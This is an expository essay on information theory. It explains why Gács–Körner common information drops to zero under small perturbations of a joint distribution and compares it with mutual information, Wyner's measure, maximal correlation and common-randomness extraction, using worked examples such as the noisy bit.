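# Why exact common information collapses under small perturbations, and what replaces it

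## What does it mean for two variables to have something in common?

In information theory, "common information" refers to several measures of what two correlated random variables share. Péter Gács and János Körner published the first in "Common information is far less than mutual information" (Problems of Control and Information Theory, 1973). Aaron Wyner published another in 1975. The measures disagree, often widely, because they are based on different meanings of "share". The question of what two variables share has also come up recently in AI research, where people want to know whether two models, or a model and a person, have the same concept.

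The online essay *approximate natural latents have exact prices* opens with Alice and Bob, who watch one room through cameras in opposite corners, each seeing only their own feed. The feeds are correlated because they show the same room, but they are not identical, and the question is what Alice and Bob both have. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (Yu and Tan, 2022) starts with two sets of pictures, one of aeroplanes against a blue sky and one of unicorns against a blue sky. Intuitively, the sets have the sky in common, so their common information should be the number of bits needed to describe it. Making that answer precise for an arbitrary pair of variables takes a few tools.

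### Measuring information

In a simpler version of the room, both cameras show a lamp, only Alice's shows a window, and only Bob's shows a door. Three independent fair coin flips determine whether the lamp is on (A), whether the window is open (B) and whether the door is open (C). Alice's view is then X = (A,B) and Bob's view is Y = (A,C).

Entropy measures how uncertain the value of a variable is, in bits:

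H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Alice's view has four equally likely values, so H(X) = 2 bits. In practice, a long run of independent draws of a variable fits into about H bits per draw, as Wyner recalled on the opening page of his 1975 paper (reproduced in Tan's 2021 *Common Information and Non-Interactive Correlation Distillation*).

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. The bar reads "given":

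H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y)

The two views together contain all three coins, or 3 bits, and Bob's view alone contains 2. The 1-bit difference is the window coin, which Bob cannot see. The conditional entropy of X given Y is zero exactly when X is a function of Y. *Characterizations of Conditional Mutual Independence* (Guo, Yeung and Guo, 2026) collects this and other standard facts.

Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one view that comes from learning the other:

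I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

For the room, this is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The quantity is symmetric, so Alice's view is as informative about Bob's as his is about hers, and it is zero exactly when the views are independent.

Conditional mutual information is the same drop for someone who already knows a further variable Q:

I(X;Y|Q) = H(X|Q) − H(X|Q,Y)

If Q is the lamp, someone who knows Q still lacks 1 bit of Alice's view, and Bob's view doesn't supply it, so I(X;Y|Q) = 1 − 1 = 0. If Q is the window, I(X;Y|Q) is 1 bit, because both views still include the lamp. Conditioning can even create dependence. Suppose an alarm rings when exactly one of the window and the door is open. Anyone who knows the state of the alarm and sees Bob's view can work out the state of the window, and so all of Alice's view. If Q is the alarm, I(X;Y|Q) is therefore 2 bits, twice I(X;Y).

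Two variables are conditionally independent given Q when, for every value q that can occur,

p(x,y|q) = p(x|q) p(y|q)

When the lamp is on, the window and the door are both open with probability 1/4, which is 1/2 times 1/2. Without that condition, the probabilities no longer multiply, because "lamp on, window open" and "lamp on, door open" occur together with probability 1/8, but the product of their separate probabilities is 1/16. Conditional independence holds exactly when I(X;Y|Q) = 0, so we can test for it with a single number.

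### An amount and a thing

In the room, the lamp accounts for the 1 bit of mutual information, but the calculation did not involve identifying the lamp. Mutual information comes from adding and subtracting the entropies of the views, and the result need not be the entropy of any variable that Alice or Bob could identify.

Razenshteyn (2011), in *Common information revisited*, describes mutual information as the saving in transmitting one message when sender and receiver both already know the other. He credits Gács and Körner with an example in which no third message, easy to extract from both, accounts for that saving. Romashchenko (2000), in *Pairs of Words with Nonmaterializable Mutual Information*, considered the same problem for strings of symbols, measuring the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. The mutual information of two strings cannot always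 be "materialized" as a third string, and Romashchenko gave a new method for constructing pairs for which this fails.

The amount of information two variables share may be all that matters to an engineer who wants to know how far a file will compress, but it is not enough for someone who wants to recover the shared thing itself, such as the brain's response to a task that several people perform in a scanner. Karakasis and Saad (2026) write for readers with this second kind of problem in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, and they use two examples to distinguish two meanings of "shared".

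In one example, two perception systems from different manufacturers label every object that passes through a road junction. Their label sets differ, so where one system has "car", the other has "sedan" and "SUV". An engineer wants to translate each system's labels into a common set, without using the sensor data, so that the two translations always agree. Translating every label as "object" meets this requirement but is useless. The most detailed common set that works has three labels: light vehicle, heavy vehicle and person. On this reading, the systems share whatever each can compute with certainty from its own output.

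In the other example, two microphones record one speaker, each with its own background noise. Neither recording determines the voice exactly, so the voice fails the standard from the junction example. But the recordings resemble each other only because of the voice, and someone who already knew it would learn nothing more about one recording from the other. On this reading, the recordings share the variable that explains their dependence, and one looks for the simplest such variable.

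Let Q be a candidate for the variable that X and Y share. One possible requirement is that X alone and Y alone each determine Q, so that H(Q|X) = 0 and H(Q|Y) = 0. Gács and Körner based their measure on this requirement. Another is that X and Y are independent given Q, so that I(X;Y|Q) = 0. Wyner based his measure on this second requirement, defining it as the fewest bits about (X,Y) that such a Q can carry.

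### The largest variable that both can compute

The Gács–Körner common information of X and Y is

max H(Q), where Q = f(X) = g(Y) with probability 1.

The maximum is over all pairs of functions f and g, which for discrete variables are lookup tables, one for Alice and one for Bob. *Gács-Körner Common Information*, a page in the manual of the software library dit, presents the definition as a game. The players know the joint distribution and may agree on their tables beforehand, but they can't communicate during the game. In each round, each player sees only their own variable and writes down a symbol. The symbols must always match, and the players want them to have as much entropy as possible.

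A picture solves the game. Draw a point for each value of X and a point for each value of Y, and join two points by an edge whenever that pair of values has positive probability. This is the support graph. For the room, it has eight edges:

| Alice's value (lamp, window) | Bob's values joined to it (lamp, door) | Component |
|---|---|---|
| off, shut | off, shut; off, open | lamp off |
| off, open | off, shut; off, open | lamp off |
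| on, shut | on, shut; on, open | lamp on |
| on, open | on, shut; on, open | lamp on |

The graph has two connected components. A path along edges links any two points in the same component, and no edge runs between the components.

The component label is the best possible Q. Suppose f and g always agree. If x can occur with y, then f(x) = g(y). If x′ can also occur with y, then f(x′) = g(y), so f(x) = f(x′). Repeating this step along the edges shows that the players must write the same symbol everywhere in a component. Any admissible Q is therefore a function of the component label and has at most its entropy. The label itself is admissible because Alice can look up the component from x, Bob can look it up from y, and a pair that can occur always lies in one component.

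Yu and Tan prove the same result with a random walk. The walk draws a value of X, then a value of Y that can occur with it, then a new value of X that can occur with that Y, and so on. The agreed symbol can never change during the walk, so each symbol covers one component or several whole ones. The optimal Q is therefore unique except for the names of its values. *Maximum Entropy Functions* (2016), a paper on data compression, defines the common variable as the component label.

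The manual's example has three components. Each player's variable takes the values 0 to 3. The pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 have probability 1/8 each, and 22 and 33 have probability 1/4 each. A player who sees 0 cannot tell whether the other sees 0 or 1, so both must lump 0 and 1 together. The values 2 and 3 can each keep their own symbol. The three symbols have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so their entropy is 1.5 bits. In dit, the user must restrict the sample space to pairs that can occur, because the common variable becomes trivial if every combination of values is included.

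How does the answer compare with mutual information? Let Q be any variable that both observers can compute. Because Q is a function of X, putting it beside X adds nothing, and I(X;Y) = I(X,Q;Y). The chain rule, which splits the information in a pair into what one member contributes and what the other then adds, turns this into I(Q;Y) + I(X;Y|Q). And because Q is also a function of Y, I(Q;Y) is simply H(Q). Altogether:

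I(X;Y) = H(Q) + I(X;Y|Q)

So Gács–Körner common information never exceeds mutual information, and the difference is the dependence between X and Y that remains given the best Q. The two measures are equal if and only if X and Y are independent given the component label.

### Where the readings agree, and where they part

In the room, every measure equals 1 bit. The component label is the state of the lamp, a fair bit, so the Gács–Körner common information is 1 bit. Mutual information is also 1 bit. For the most economical explanation, suppose X and Y are independent given some Q. The lamp's state is part of both views, so given Q it must be independent of itself, which is possible only if Q determines it. Q therefore carries at least 1 bit about the views. The lamp's state alone carries exactly 1 bit, so it is the most economical explanation. Guo and colleagues show that this holds generally,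 in that if two overlapping groups of variables are conditionally independent, their overlap must be a function of the variable conditioned on.

Wyner began with the same kind of pair, X = (X′,V) and Y = (Y′,V) with X′, Y′ and V independent, and called H(V) a natural measure of what they have in common. He then asked how far an arbitrary pair can be represented this way, with one common part and two private parts. If every pair could be, H(V) would largely settle how to measure what two variables have in common.

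Karakasis and Saad give a small example in which neither variable fully reveals what the two share. Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each watching a lamp. One power supply (A) feeds both lamps, and each lamp has its own switch (B and C). Fair coins again set all three. A lamp shines only if the supply and its switch are both on, so X is the product A·B and Y is the product A·C. By any ordinary standard, the supply is what the two lamps have in common, and it explains all of their dependence. But neither observer can always tell whether it is on. When Alice's lamp shines, she knows that the supply is on, but when her lamp is dark, the supply is still on with probability 1/3. All four combinations of light and dark can occur, so the support graph is connected and Alice and Bob can agree with certainty only on a constant. The Gács–Körner common information is therefore 0 bits, although the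 mutual information is about 0.074 bits.

### Two minds and one noisy world

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, apply the question to agents, artificial or human. Two agents can make identical predictions about everything they observe and still use different latents, the unobserved variables in their models that help explain what they observe. Wentworth and Lorell trace this worry to the philosopher W. V. Quine. In practice, concepts do seem to converge. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which suggests that they had already singled out the likely referents, and researchers find structure inside neural networks that people can recognise. But someone who wants to find a human concept inside an AI system would like a guarantee that concepts converge, and these observations do not provide one.

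Wentworth and Lorell look for shared information in variables that can be computed from each part of the data and are sufficient to explain the dependence between the parts. An agent can count on translating a variable that meets both conditions into another agent's terms. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives the example of a die of unknown bias. If a researcher finds activity in a network that approximately meets both conditions for a set of rolls, that activity must nearly match what another agent, Alice, calls "the bias of the die".

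The lamp in the room meets both conditions perfectly, but only because both cameras show it without error. Real instruments sometimes misread. The simplest pair with such a fault is the noisy bit, which is the example used from here on. X is a fair bit. Y copies X, except that with probability 0.01 a fresh fair bit replaces the copy. The replacement matches X half the time, so X and Y differ with probability 0.005. The pairs 00 and 11 have probability 0.4975 each, and the pairs 01 and 10 have probability 0.0025 each.

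## Why does a little noise reduce exact common information to zero?

Without the noise, Y in the noisy bit is a perfect copy of X. Only the pairs 00 and 11 can occur, so the support graph has two components, and Alice and Bob can both write down the bit. Their Gács–Körner common information is 1 bit. The noise makes the pairs 01 and 10 possible as well. Alice's table f and Bob's table g must agree on every pair that can occur, which gives three equations:

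- f(0) = g(0), because 00 can occur
- f(0) = g(1), because 01 can occur
- f(1) = g(1), because 11 can occur

All four entries are therefore equal. Alice and Bob can write only a constant, and their common information is 0 bits.

The proof did not use the pair 10 or the size of any probability. The second equation would hold even if 01 had a probability of one in a billion, because f and g must agree with probability 1 and so cannot differ on any pair with positive probability.

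The same thing happens in larger tables. The agreed symbol is constant on each component of the support graph, so if a new edge joins two components, Alice and Bob must use the same symbol for both. If the components have probabilities a and b, adding an edge of negligible probability between them reduces the exact common information by (a+b)·h(a/(a+b)) bits, where h(p) is the entropy of a bit that is 1 with probability p. Making the edge rarer does not reduce this loss.

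The noise that reduces the exact common information to zero lowers the mutual information by less than 5%. X and Y differ with probability 0.005, so I(X;Y) = 1 − h(0.005), which is about 0.955 bits, compared with 1 bit without noise.

The gap can be much wider. *An information theoretic condition for perfect reconstruction* (Delsol, Rioul and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which X takes one of N equally likely values arranged in a ring. Y equals X with probability 1 − ε and is otherwise the next value along. At ε = 0, the common information is log₂ N bits. For any ε between 0 and 1, the possible pairs (X, Y) connect all the values in the ring, so the common information is zero. With 1,024 values and ε = 0.01, common information falls from 10 bits to 0, while mutual information falls from 10 bits to about 9.92.

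In *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems*, Banerjee (2014) takes an example much like the room with the lamp and moves a fraction δ of the probability to pairs that cross between the two components. Any positive δ reduces the exact common information from one bit to zero. Banerjee also notes that it stays at zero even if deleting a few improbable edges would split the graph into many large components.

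Mutual information doesn't collapse in this way because small changes to the variables change it only slightly. Delsol and colleagues define the distance between two variables as D(X,Y) = H(X|Y) + H(Y|X), and they show that replacing X by X′ and Y by Y′ changes mutual information by at most 2(D(X,X′) + D(Y,Y′)). In the noisy bit, X stays the same and the noisy Y is about 0.091 bits from the perfect copy, so the bound allows a change of about 0.18 bits. The actual change is 0.045 bits. No such bound exists for common information, because its components depend only on which pairs have nonzero probability. The sizes of those probabilities matter only once the components are fixed.

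### Almost every distribution

Fix the alphabets, with m possible values for X and n for Y. A joint distribution is then a table of mn probabilities that add up to 1, and the set of all such tables is a solid body with mn − 1 dimensions. If a table has no zeros, every value of X is joined to every value of Y, so the common information is zero. These tables make up almost the whole body, in three senses:

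- They form an open set. If the smallest entry is p, any change of less than p in each entry leaves every entry positive.
- They are dense. Mixing any table with a tiny amount of the uniform table removes all its zeros, so every table has zero-free tables arbitrarily close to it.
- They have full measure. A table with a zero lies on one of the flat faces of the body, and a finite number of faces has no volume.

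For two binary variables, the joint distributions form a tetrahedron, and each corner gives one of the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 probability one. Common information is positive only on the edge that mixes 00 with 11 and the opposite edge that mixes 01 with 10, excluding their endpoints. It is zero even on most of the surface, because a single zero in a two-by-two table leaves the graph connected. Larger tables need more zeros for common information to be positive. The room has sixteen combinations of views, and the lamp is common information only because all eight combinations in which the cameras disagree about it have probability exactly zero.

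"Almost every" here refers to volume, which may not match how often distributions occur in practice. For example, a mechanism that rules out certain pairs always produces a distribution on a face. But any noise that gives every pair a positive probability, however small, moves the distribution off the faces.

### A break in one direction

A small change can greatly reduce common information but cannot greatly increase it. Let p be the smallest positive entry of a table. If every entry changes by less than p, every edge of the old support graph survives. New edges may appear, but they can only merge the components that contain the old values.

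A small change can still increase exact common information slightly, in two ways. It may shift the probabilities of the components towards equality, which raises the entropy of the label, or it may introduce a new value that forms a tiny component of its own. For example, suppose X and Y are both always 0, and a change makes them both 1 with probability 0.001. They now have h(0.001), or about 0.011 bits, in common. Both kinds of gain shrink to zero as the change does. Exact common information is therefore upper semicontinuous, meaning that its value can drop suddenly as one moves away from a point but cannot jump up.

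How small the change has to be depends on the table. In the noisy bit, the smallest entry is 0.0025, so changing every entry by less than that leaves the common information at exactly zero. Removing both rare pairs restores it to one bit.

Wang, Ishwar and Rane (2014), in *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives*, prove that Wyner's common information is uniformly continuous on a fixed finite alphabet. A small change in the distribution therefore changes it only slightly, with one bound that holds for all distributions. Exact common information collapses because it requires each view to determine Q, and other measures of what two variables share need not collapse.

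### Private randomness does not help

Alice and Bob do no better if they also flip their own coins instead of relying only on fixed tables. Once Alice has seen x and Bob has seen y, her symbol depends only on her coins and his only on his, so the two symbols are independent. Independent symbols can match with certainty only if neither varies, so x must still determine Alice's symbol and y Bob's, as in the fixed tables.

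A weaker requirement leaves more room for chance. Let Q be any random variable, perhaps one that neither observer can compute, and require only that once either view is known, the other says nothing more about Q:

I(Q;Y|X) = 0 and I(Q;X|Y) = 0

These two quantities are the stochastic redundancy errors of Q. Information theorists call the pair the double Markov conditions. A noisy reading of the lamp in the room meets them. If Q reports the lamp's state but is wrong at random one time in ten, then someone who has seen the first camera can't guess Q any better by also seeing the second.

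The noisy bit has no useful Q even under these conditions. For every pair (x,y) that can occur, they require

p(q|x) = p(q|x,y) = p(q|y)

Q therefore has the same distribution given a value of X as it does given any value of Y joined to that value by an edge. Following the edges, as in the collapse proof, shows that this distribution is constant on each component. The noisy bit has one component, so Q has the same distribution whatever Alice and Bob see. Q may have high entropy, but it carries no information about what they see.

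Csirmaz (2023), in *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem*, uses the probability table to make the argument. One condition makes the distribution of Q the same along each row, and the other makes it the same along each column. Moves along rows and columns reach every possible pair in a block, so Q has the same distribution throughout the block. Yu and Tan use the same step to prove a formula due to Ahlswede and Körner, in which Gács–Körner common information is the largest value of I(X,Y;Q) over all Q that meet both conditions. Allowing Q to be random therefore gives no higher value than using fixed tables. For example, the noisy reading of the lamp carries about 0.53 bits, while the lamp itself carries 1 bit. Gács and Körner proved that coding long sequences of observations with a vanishing chance of disagreement does not raise the value either.

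This version also gives a second proof that common information can jump up at a limit but not down. Csirmaz writes common information as I(X;Y) minus the smallest I(X;Y|Q) achievable by any Q that meets the two conditions. If a sequence of tables converges, the best Q for each table never needs more than mn + 3 values, so some subsequence of these variables converges too. Conditional mutual information is continuous, so the limiting Q meets both conditions for the limiting table. The limiting table therefore has at least as much common information as the limit of the values along that subsequence.

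### Maximal correlation

The noisy bit and a pair of independent bits both have zero common information, although one pair is almost identical and the other is unrelated. Maximal correlation separates them. It is the highest correlation that any function of X can have with any function of Y:

ρₘ(X;Y) = sup E[f(X)g(Y)]

where f(X) and g(Y) both have mean 0 and variance 1, and "sup" means the least upper bound, which f and g may approach without reaching. Rényi (1959), in *On Measures of Dependence*, set out seven postulates for a measure of dependence and showed that maximal correlation satisfies all of them.

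For a fair bit, only two functions have mean 0 and variance 1. One codes the values as −1 and +1, and the other swaps the signs. The best choice for the noisy bit is to code both views the same way. The product f(X)g(Y) is then +1 with probability 0.995 and −1 with probability 0.005, so the maximal correlation is 0.99. Changing the noise level gives the following values:

| Probability that a fresh bit replaces the copy | Gács–Körner common information (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Maximal correlation |
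|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.955 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.714 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The link with common information comes from expanding a square. For functions with mean 0 and variance 1,

E[(f(X) − g(Y))²] = 2 − 2E[f(X)g(Y)]

The left side is zero exactly when f(X) and g(Y) are always equal, and the right side is zero exactly when their correlation is 1. So Alice and Bob can both compute some nonconstant variable if and only if some f(X) and g(Y) have correlation 1. For the noisy bit, both sides equal 0.02, since the coded values differ by 2 with probability 0.005.

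In 1975, the information theorist Hans Witsenhausen turned this into the criterion that common information is positive if and only if ρₘ(X;Y) = 1. According to Karakasis and Saad, the criterion holds if X or Y has a finite alphabet, or if the ratio of the joint density to the product of the separate densities is square-integrable, meaning that its square has a finite average when X and Y are drawn independently.

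Some condition is needed because a supremum of 1 may not be reached. Let X take the values 0, 1, 2, ..., each with positive probability, and let Y copy X, except that a value k turns into 0 with probability 1/(k+1). For large k, the events X = k and Y = k almost always occur together, and the correlation between their indicators approaches 1 as k grows, so the maximal correlation is 1. But every value of X can occur with Y = 0, so the support graph is connected and the common information is zero.

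Witsenhausen's criterion says only whether anything is common. For finite alphabets, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *Separable Computation of Information Measures*, show what the common variable is made of. They expand the dependence between X and Y as

p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)) = 1 + Σ σᵢ fᵢ(x) gᵢ(y)

The functions fᵢ have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another, and so are the gᵢ. Each σᵢ is the correlation between fᵢ(X) and gᵢ(Y), and the largest σᵢ is the maximal correlation. If f contains fᵢ with weight α and g contains gᵢ with weight β, that part contributes

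α² − 2σᵢαβ + β²

to the average squared difference between f(X) and g(Y). When σᵢ is below 1, this is positive unless both weights are zero. Functions that always agree can therefore use only the parts with σᵢ exactly 1, and the common variable consists of all of those parts together. The noisy bit has a single part, with σ = 0.99. Its contribution is α² − 1.98αβ + β², so the only way to remove the disagreement is to remove the part altogether.

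Witsenhausen also had a geometric picture, which Karakasis and Saad describe. The zero-mean functions of X form one space, those of Y form another, and the maximal correlation is the cosine of the smallest angle between the two spaces. Common information is positive when the spaces share a direction. For the noisy bit, each space is a line, and the angle between the lines is about 8 degrees.

Maximal correlation can also jump, although it does not in the table above. *Generalized Common Informations* (2016) considers the maximal correlation between X and Y given each possible value of a third variable U, and finds that the largest of these may be discontinuous where a value of U has probability zero. In the noisy bit, let U record whether a fresh bit replaced the copy. When there is no replacement, X and Y are identical, so the largest conditional maximal correlation is 1 however rarely this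 happens, and it drops to 0 only if the copy is always replaced.

### Gaussian pairs

Many models of sensor readings and other continuous data use jointly Gaussian variables, whose joint density is a bell-shaped hill over the plane. Let X and Y be such a pair, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and with correlation ρ strictly between −1 and 1. An expansion like Xu and Zheng's exists for them:

p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)) = 1 + ρH₁(x)H₁(y) + ρ²H₂(x)H₂(y) + …

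Here Hₖ is the k-th Hermite polynomial, scaled to have variance 1. These polynomials are uncorrelated under the bell curve, and H₁(x) is x. The first coefficient is the largest in absolute value, so the maximal correlation is |ρ|, and transforming the two variables cannot make them more strongly correlated. The average squared ratio is 1 + ρ² + ρ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − ρ²), which is finite, so Witsenhausen's criterion applies and the common information is zero.

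A shorter argument gives the same answer. The Gaussian pair has a joint density that is positive everywhere in the plane, so if f(X) = g(Y) with probability 1, the equation would also hold with probability 1 for independent X and Y. Then f(X) and g(Y) would be independent and equal with probability 1, so both must be constant.

The pair's mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), which is about 2.83 bits at ρ = 0.99 and grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. The readings of two thermometers in one room, modelled as a Gaussian pair, could agree to many decimal places and still have no exact common information.

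### Estimating it from samples

Exact common information is easy to calculate when the probability table is known. Delsol and colleagues give an algorithm that searches the support graph and rearranges the table into blocks, one for each component. It looks at each entry once, so the work grows with the square of the total number of values. Estimating exact common information from data is harder. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *Continuity and Additivity Properties of Information Decompositions*, observe that a quantity that vanishes except on a set of measure zero is difficult to estimate.

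The obvious way to estimate exact common information is from the observed frequency of each pair, which gives zero probability to any pair that has not yet occurred. A run of 100 draws from the noisy bit contains no mismatch with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. In those runs, the estimate is close to 1 bit, although the true value is 0. With 1,000 draws, the chance of this error falls below 1%.

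For any fixed finite distribution, the estimate eventually settles on the right answer, because every possible pair eventually turns up. But the time this takes depends on the rarest links between components, and no sample can rule out a rarer link that hasn't yet appeared. If the views differed with probability 0.003, a thousand draws would still all match about 5% of the time. However long the run of matches, some smaller probability of mismatch explains it almost as well as a perfect copy does. No finite sample can therefore establish that the common information is positive unless we know something else about the mechanism.

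Large alphabets make the error worse. Suppose X and Y are independent and each has a million equally likely values. In 100 draws, there is about a 99% chance that no value of either variable repeats. Each observed pair then forms its own component, and the estimate is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, even though the variables have nothing in common. Estimating mutual information from the same counts also gives 6.6 bits, but mutual information does not depend critically on pairs too rare to appear in the data. Learned functions can have the same problem. Karakasis and Saad warn that if the functions applied to each view come from a rich enough class, they can agree on the training samples even if the views share nothing.

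A common remedy for unseen events is to add a small amount to every count. When estimating exact common information, this makes every pair of values possible, so the estimate is zero whatever the data. The estimate therefore depends on how the analyst treats empty cells.

### Where the zeros are real

The exact measure can be the right one when some pairs of values are impossible. For example, suppose a whole number from 0 to 11 is picked at random, and Alice is given its remainder on division by 6 and Bob its remainder on division by 4. Both can tell whether the number is odd or even, and they can agree on nothing else. Their common information and mutual information are both 1 bit. However much data is collected, Alice's remainder will never be odd when Bob's is even, because each remainder is odd only when the number itself is odd.

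Similarly, two programs that read the same stored record have all of it in common if the copying is free of errors. The two labelling systems at the road junction can agree exactly on "light vehicle" if a sedan is never given a label from another group. In each case, we assign zero probabilities based on what we know about how the data arose, so they are only as reliable as that knowledge. If one system put a single pedestrian in the wrong group, two of the junction's three components would join.

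The effect of noise on common information matters in cryptography. Suppose Alice and Bob want to compute something from their private inputs without either learning more than their own input and output reveal. Both follow the agreed procedure but may study everything they see. Error-free messages alone are not enough for every such task, and Wang and colleagues determine which additional resources are. A supply of correlated pairs makes every task possible exactly when the common information of the pairs is less than their mutual information. Perfectly shared bits don't meet this condition, because both quantities equal 1 bit. The noise reduces the common information to 0 but the mutual information only to 0.955 bits, so Alice and Bob can use the noisy bits to carry out any computation of this kind securely.

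## Does allowing rare or small disagreements restore it?

Gács and Körner's 1973 problem already allows rare disagreements. Alice sees a long sequence Xⁿ = (X₁, …, Xₙ) of independent draws, and Bob sees the matching sequence Yⁿ. Without communicating, she computes f(Xⁿ) and he computes g(Yⁿ). Their results may differ, as long as the probability of a difference shrinks to zero as n grows. The problem is to find how many bits per position they can agree on.

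Allowing long sequences and a small chance of error usually helps a great deal. If Alice could choose her sequence and Bob received it with the noise of the noisy bit, an error-correcting code would let her send him almost 0.955 bits per position with a vanishing chance of error.

Allowing rare or small disagreements does not help here. By the Gács–Körner theorem, the highest attainable rate is still the single-sample value, the entropy of the component label. In the room with the lamp, Alice and Bob can agree on 1 bit per position by writing down the lamp's state each time, but with the noisy bit their rate is 0. Csirmaz states the theorem with a tolerance in bits instead of a probability. Someone who knows either sequence may still have up to nε bits of uncertainty about the shared variable, for any positive ε. As ε shrinks to zero, the highest attainable rate again approaches the single-sample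 value. Csirmaz's short proof uses a region described in a later section.

Codes fail here because Alice can't choose her sequence. A code uses only a few sequences, so far apart that noise rarely turns one into another, but Alice's draws can land anywhere, including halfway between two of the code's sequences. Yu and Tan make this comparison exact by letting a sender choose a message and flip private coins, while requiring the transmitted sequence to have exactly the distribution of independent draws of X. The capacity of the channel then equals the Gács–Körner common information. For the noisy bit, this constraint reduces the capacity from 0.955 bits per position to zero.

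### Agreeing on one bit

Let Alice's function f return −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let Bob's function g also return −1 or +1. They differ with probability (1 − E[fg])/2. Since f has mean 0 and variance 1, and g has variance at most 1, E[fg] cannot exceed the maximal correlation of the two sequences. Therefore

Pr(f(Xⁿ) ≠ g(Yⁿ)) ≥ (1 − ρₘ(Xⁿ;Yⁿ))/2

Longer sequences do not raise the maximal correlation. In *Communication for Generating Correlation*, Sudan, Tyagi and Watanabe (2019) recall that the maximal correlation of a sequence of independent pairs equals the largest maximal correlation of any single pair. If each bit in the noisy-bit example is coded as −1 or +1, any function of Alice's sequence is a constant plus a weighted sum of products of her bits. A product of j bits has correlation 0.99ʲ with the same product on Bob's side and zero correlation with every other product,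 so no functions of the two sequences are more correlated than a single pair of bits.

The disagreement is therefore at least (1 − 0.99)/2 = 0.005, however long the sequences are. Alice and Bob reach this minimum by each reading off their first bit.

Using more of the data makes them disagree more often. If each reports the majority value in a very long sequence, they disagree about 4.5% of the time, nine times as often as on the first bit. If each reports whether the first 100 bits contain an odd number of ones, they disagree about 32% of the time. Averaging doesn't help because the bits are independent coin flips, with no fixed quantity behind them to estimate. The majority is often narrow, so a few mismatches can reverse it.

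The same bound proves the theorem for the noisy bit. Suppose Alice and Bob write symbols from a large set and disagree with probability d. Divide the symbols into two groups, and let p be the probability that Alice's symbol falls in the first group. The two players can disagree about the group only when they disagree about the symbol, and the correlation bound then gives

p(1 − p) ≤ d / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50d

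If d is tiny, every group of symbols has a probability close to 0 or close to 1. As symbols are added to a group one at a time, its probability goes from 0 to 1, so at some step it must jump from near 0 to near 1. The symbol added at that step therefore has a probability close to 1. With d = 0.0001, Alice writes that symbol more than 99% of the time, and her output has a rate of at most about 0.005 bits per position. The rate goes to zero as d does.

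For pairs that do have exact common information, Yu and Tan give a similar argument, using a lemma by Imre Csiszár and Prakash Narayan. If two outputs almost always agree, each is almost a function of the sequence of component labels, so neither can have a higher rate than the labels.

### Tolerating a fixed chance of disagreement

The theorem so far does not cover the case where Alice and Bob accept a chance of disagreement that never shrinks, such as 1% or even 90%. Information theorists call a limit that holds for any fixed error probability below 1 a strong converse. Yu and Tan explain that whether common information has a strong converse depends on how we measure the rate.

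Gács and Körner counted the symbols that Alice might write and required them to be almost equally likely. With this definition, a strong converse holds. Accepting a 90% chance of disagreement does not raise the rate, because at any higher rate the chance of disagreement tends to 1.

Csiszár and Narayan measured the rate by the entropy of Alice's output and dropped the requirement of near-equal probabilities. Their version has no strong converse, because Alice can store a lot of entropy in a rare event. Suppose she writes down her whole sequence if its first seven bits are all 0, which happens with probability 1/128, and otherwise writes "nothing". Bob always writes "nothing". They disagree less than 1% of the time, yet Alice's output has an entropy of about 1/128 of a bit per position. Bob's output has no entropy, so they share none of hers. The entropy Alice can add this way vanishes only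 as the allowed probability of disagreement goes to zero, and in that limit the two definitions give the same rate.

### Agreeing on many bits

If Alice and Bob each read off 1,000 positions of the noisy bit, about 995 match on average. Bogdanov and Mossel (2010) note in *On extracting common random bits from correlated sources* that no scheme gives a higher expected number of matching bits. But the probability that all 1,000 match is only 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.007.

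Their work has a practical motive. Engineers can read an identifying string from the random manufacturing differences in a circuit, but two readings of the same circuit differ slightly. Bogdanov and Mossel ask whether a cleverer way of extracting the string would make identical readings more likely. If each position differs with probability ε and both outputs are k fair bits, they prove that the two outputs agree with probability at most

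2^(−kε/(1−ε))

This bound comes from the hypercontractive inequality, which limits how likely a sequence in a small set is to stay there after noise is added. If a set has probability p, the chance that both Xⁿ and Yⁿ lie in it is at most p^(1/(1−ε)). The set of sequences for which Alice writes a particular string has probability 2⁻ᵏ. Summing this limit over the 2ᵏ possible strings gives the bound when Alice and Bob use the same function, and a further inequality extends it to different functions.

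For the noisy bit, where ε = 0.005, the bound compares with simple reading as follows:

| Number of bits | Probability of full agreement, reading bits off | Upper bound for any scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| 10 | 0.951 | 0.966 |
| 100 | 0.606 | 0.706 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.031 |

If Alice and Bob want a 50% chance of agreeing on every bit, they can get 138 bits by reading, and no scheme can give them more than 199. If they want to agree 99% of the time, they can have at most two bits, even if they record for a year.

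Some schemes beat simple reading. In Bogdanov and Mossel's construction, the players agree beforehand on a random set of 2ᵏ widely scattered sequences. Each player finds the member closest to their own sequence and writes down its k-bit number. They agree with probability at least 0.003/√(kε) times the upper bound. At the noisy bit's noise level, this guarantee exceeds simple reading's success probability only from about 4,850 bits, where the chance of full agreement is around 3 in 100 billion.

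With larger alphabets, there is even less to gain over simply reading off symbols. *On extracting common random bits from correlated sources on large alphabets* (Chan, Mossel and Neeman, 2012) considers symbols with s possible values, each replaced by a fresh one with probability ε. Reading off k symbols succeeds with probability (1 − ε + ε/s)ᵏ. As s grows, the best possible success rate per symbol approaches 1 − ε, the same limit as for simple reading, and constructions like the one above do much worse.

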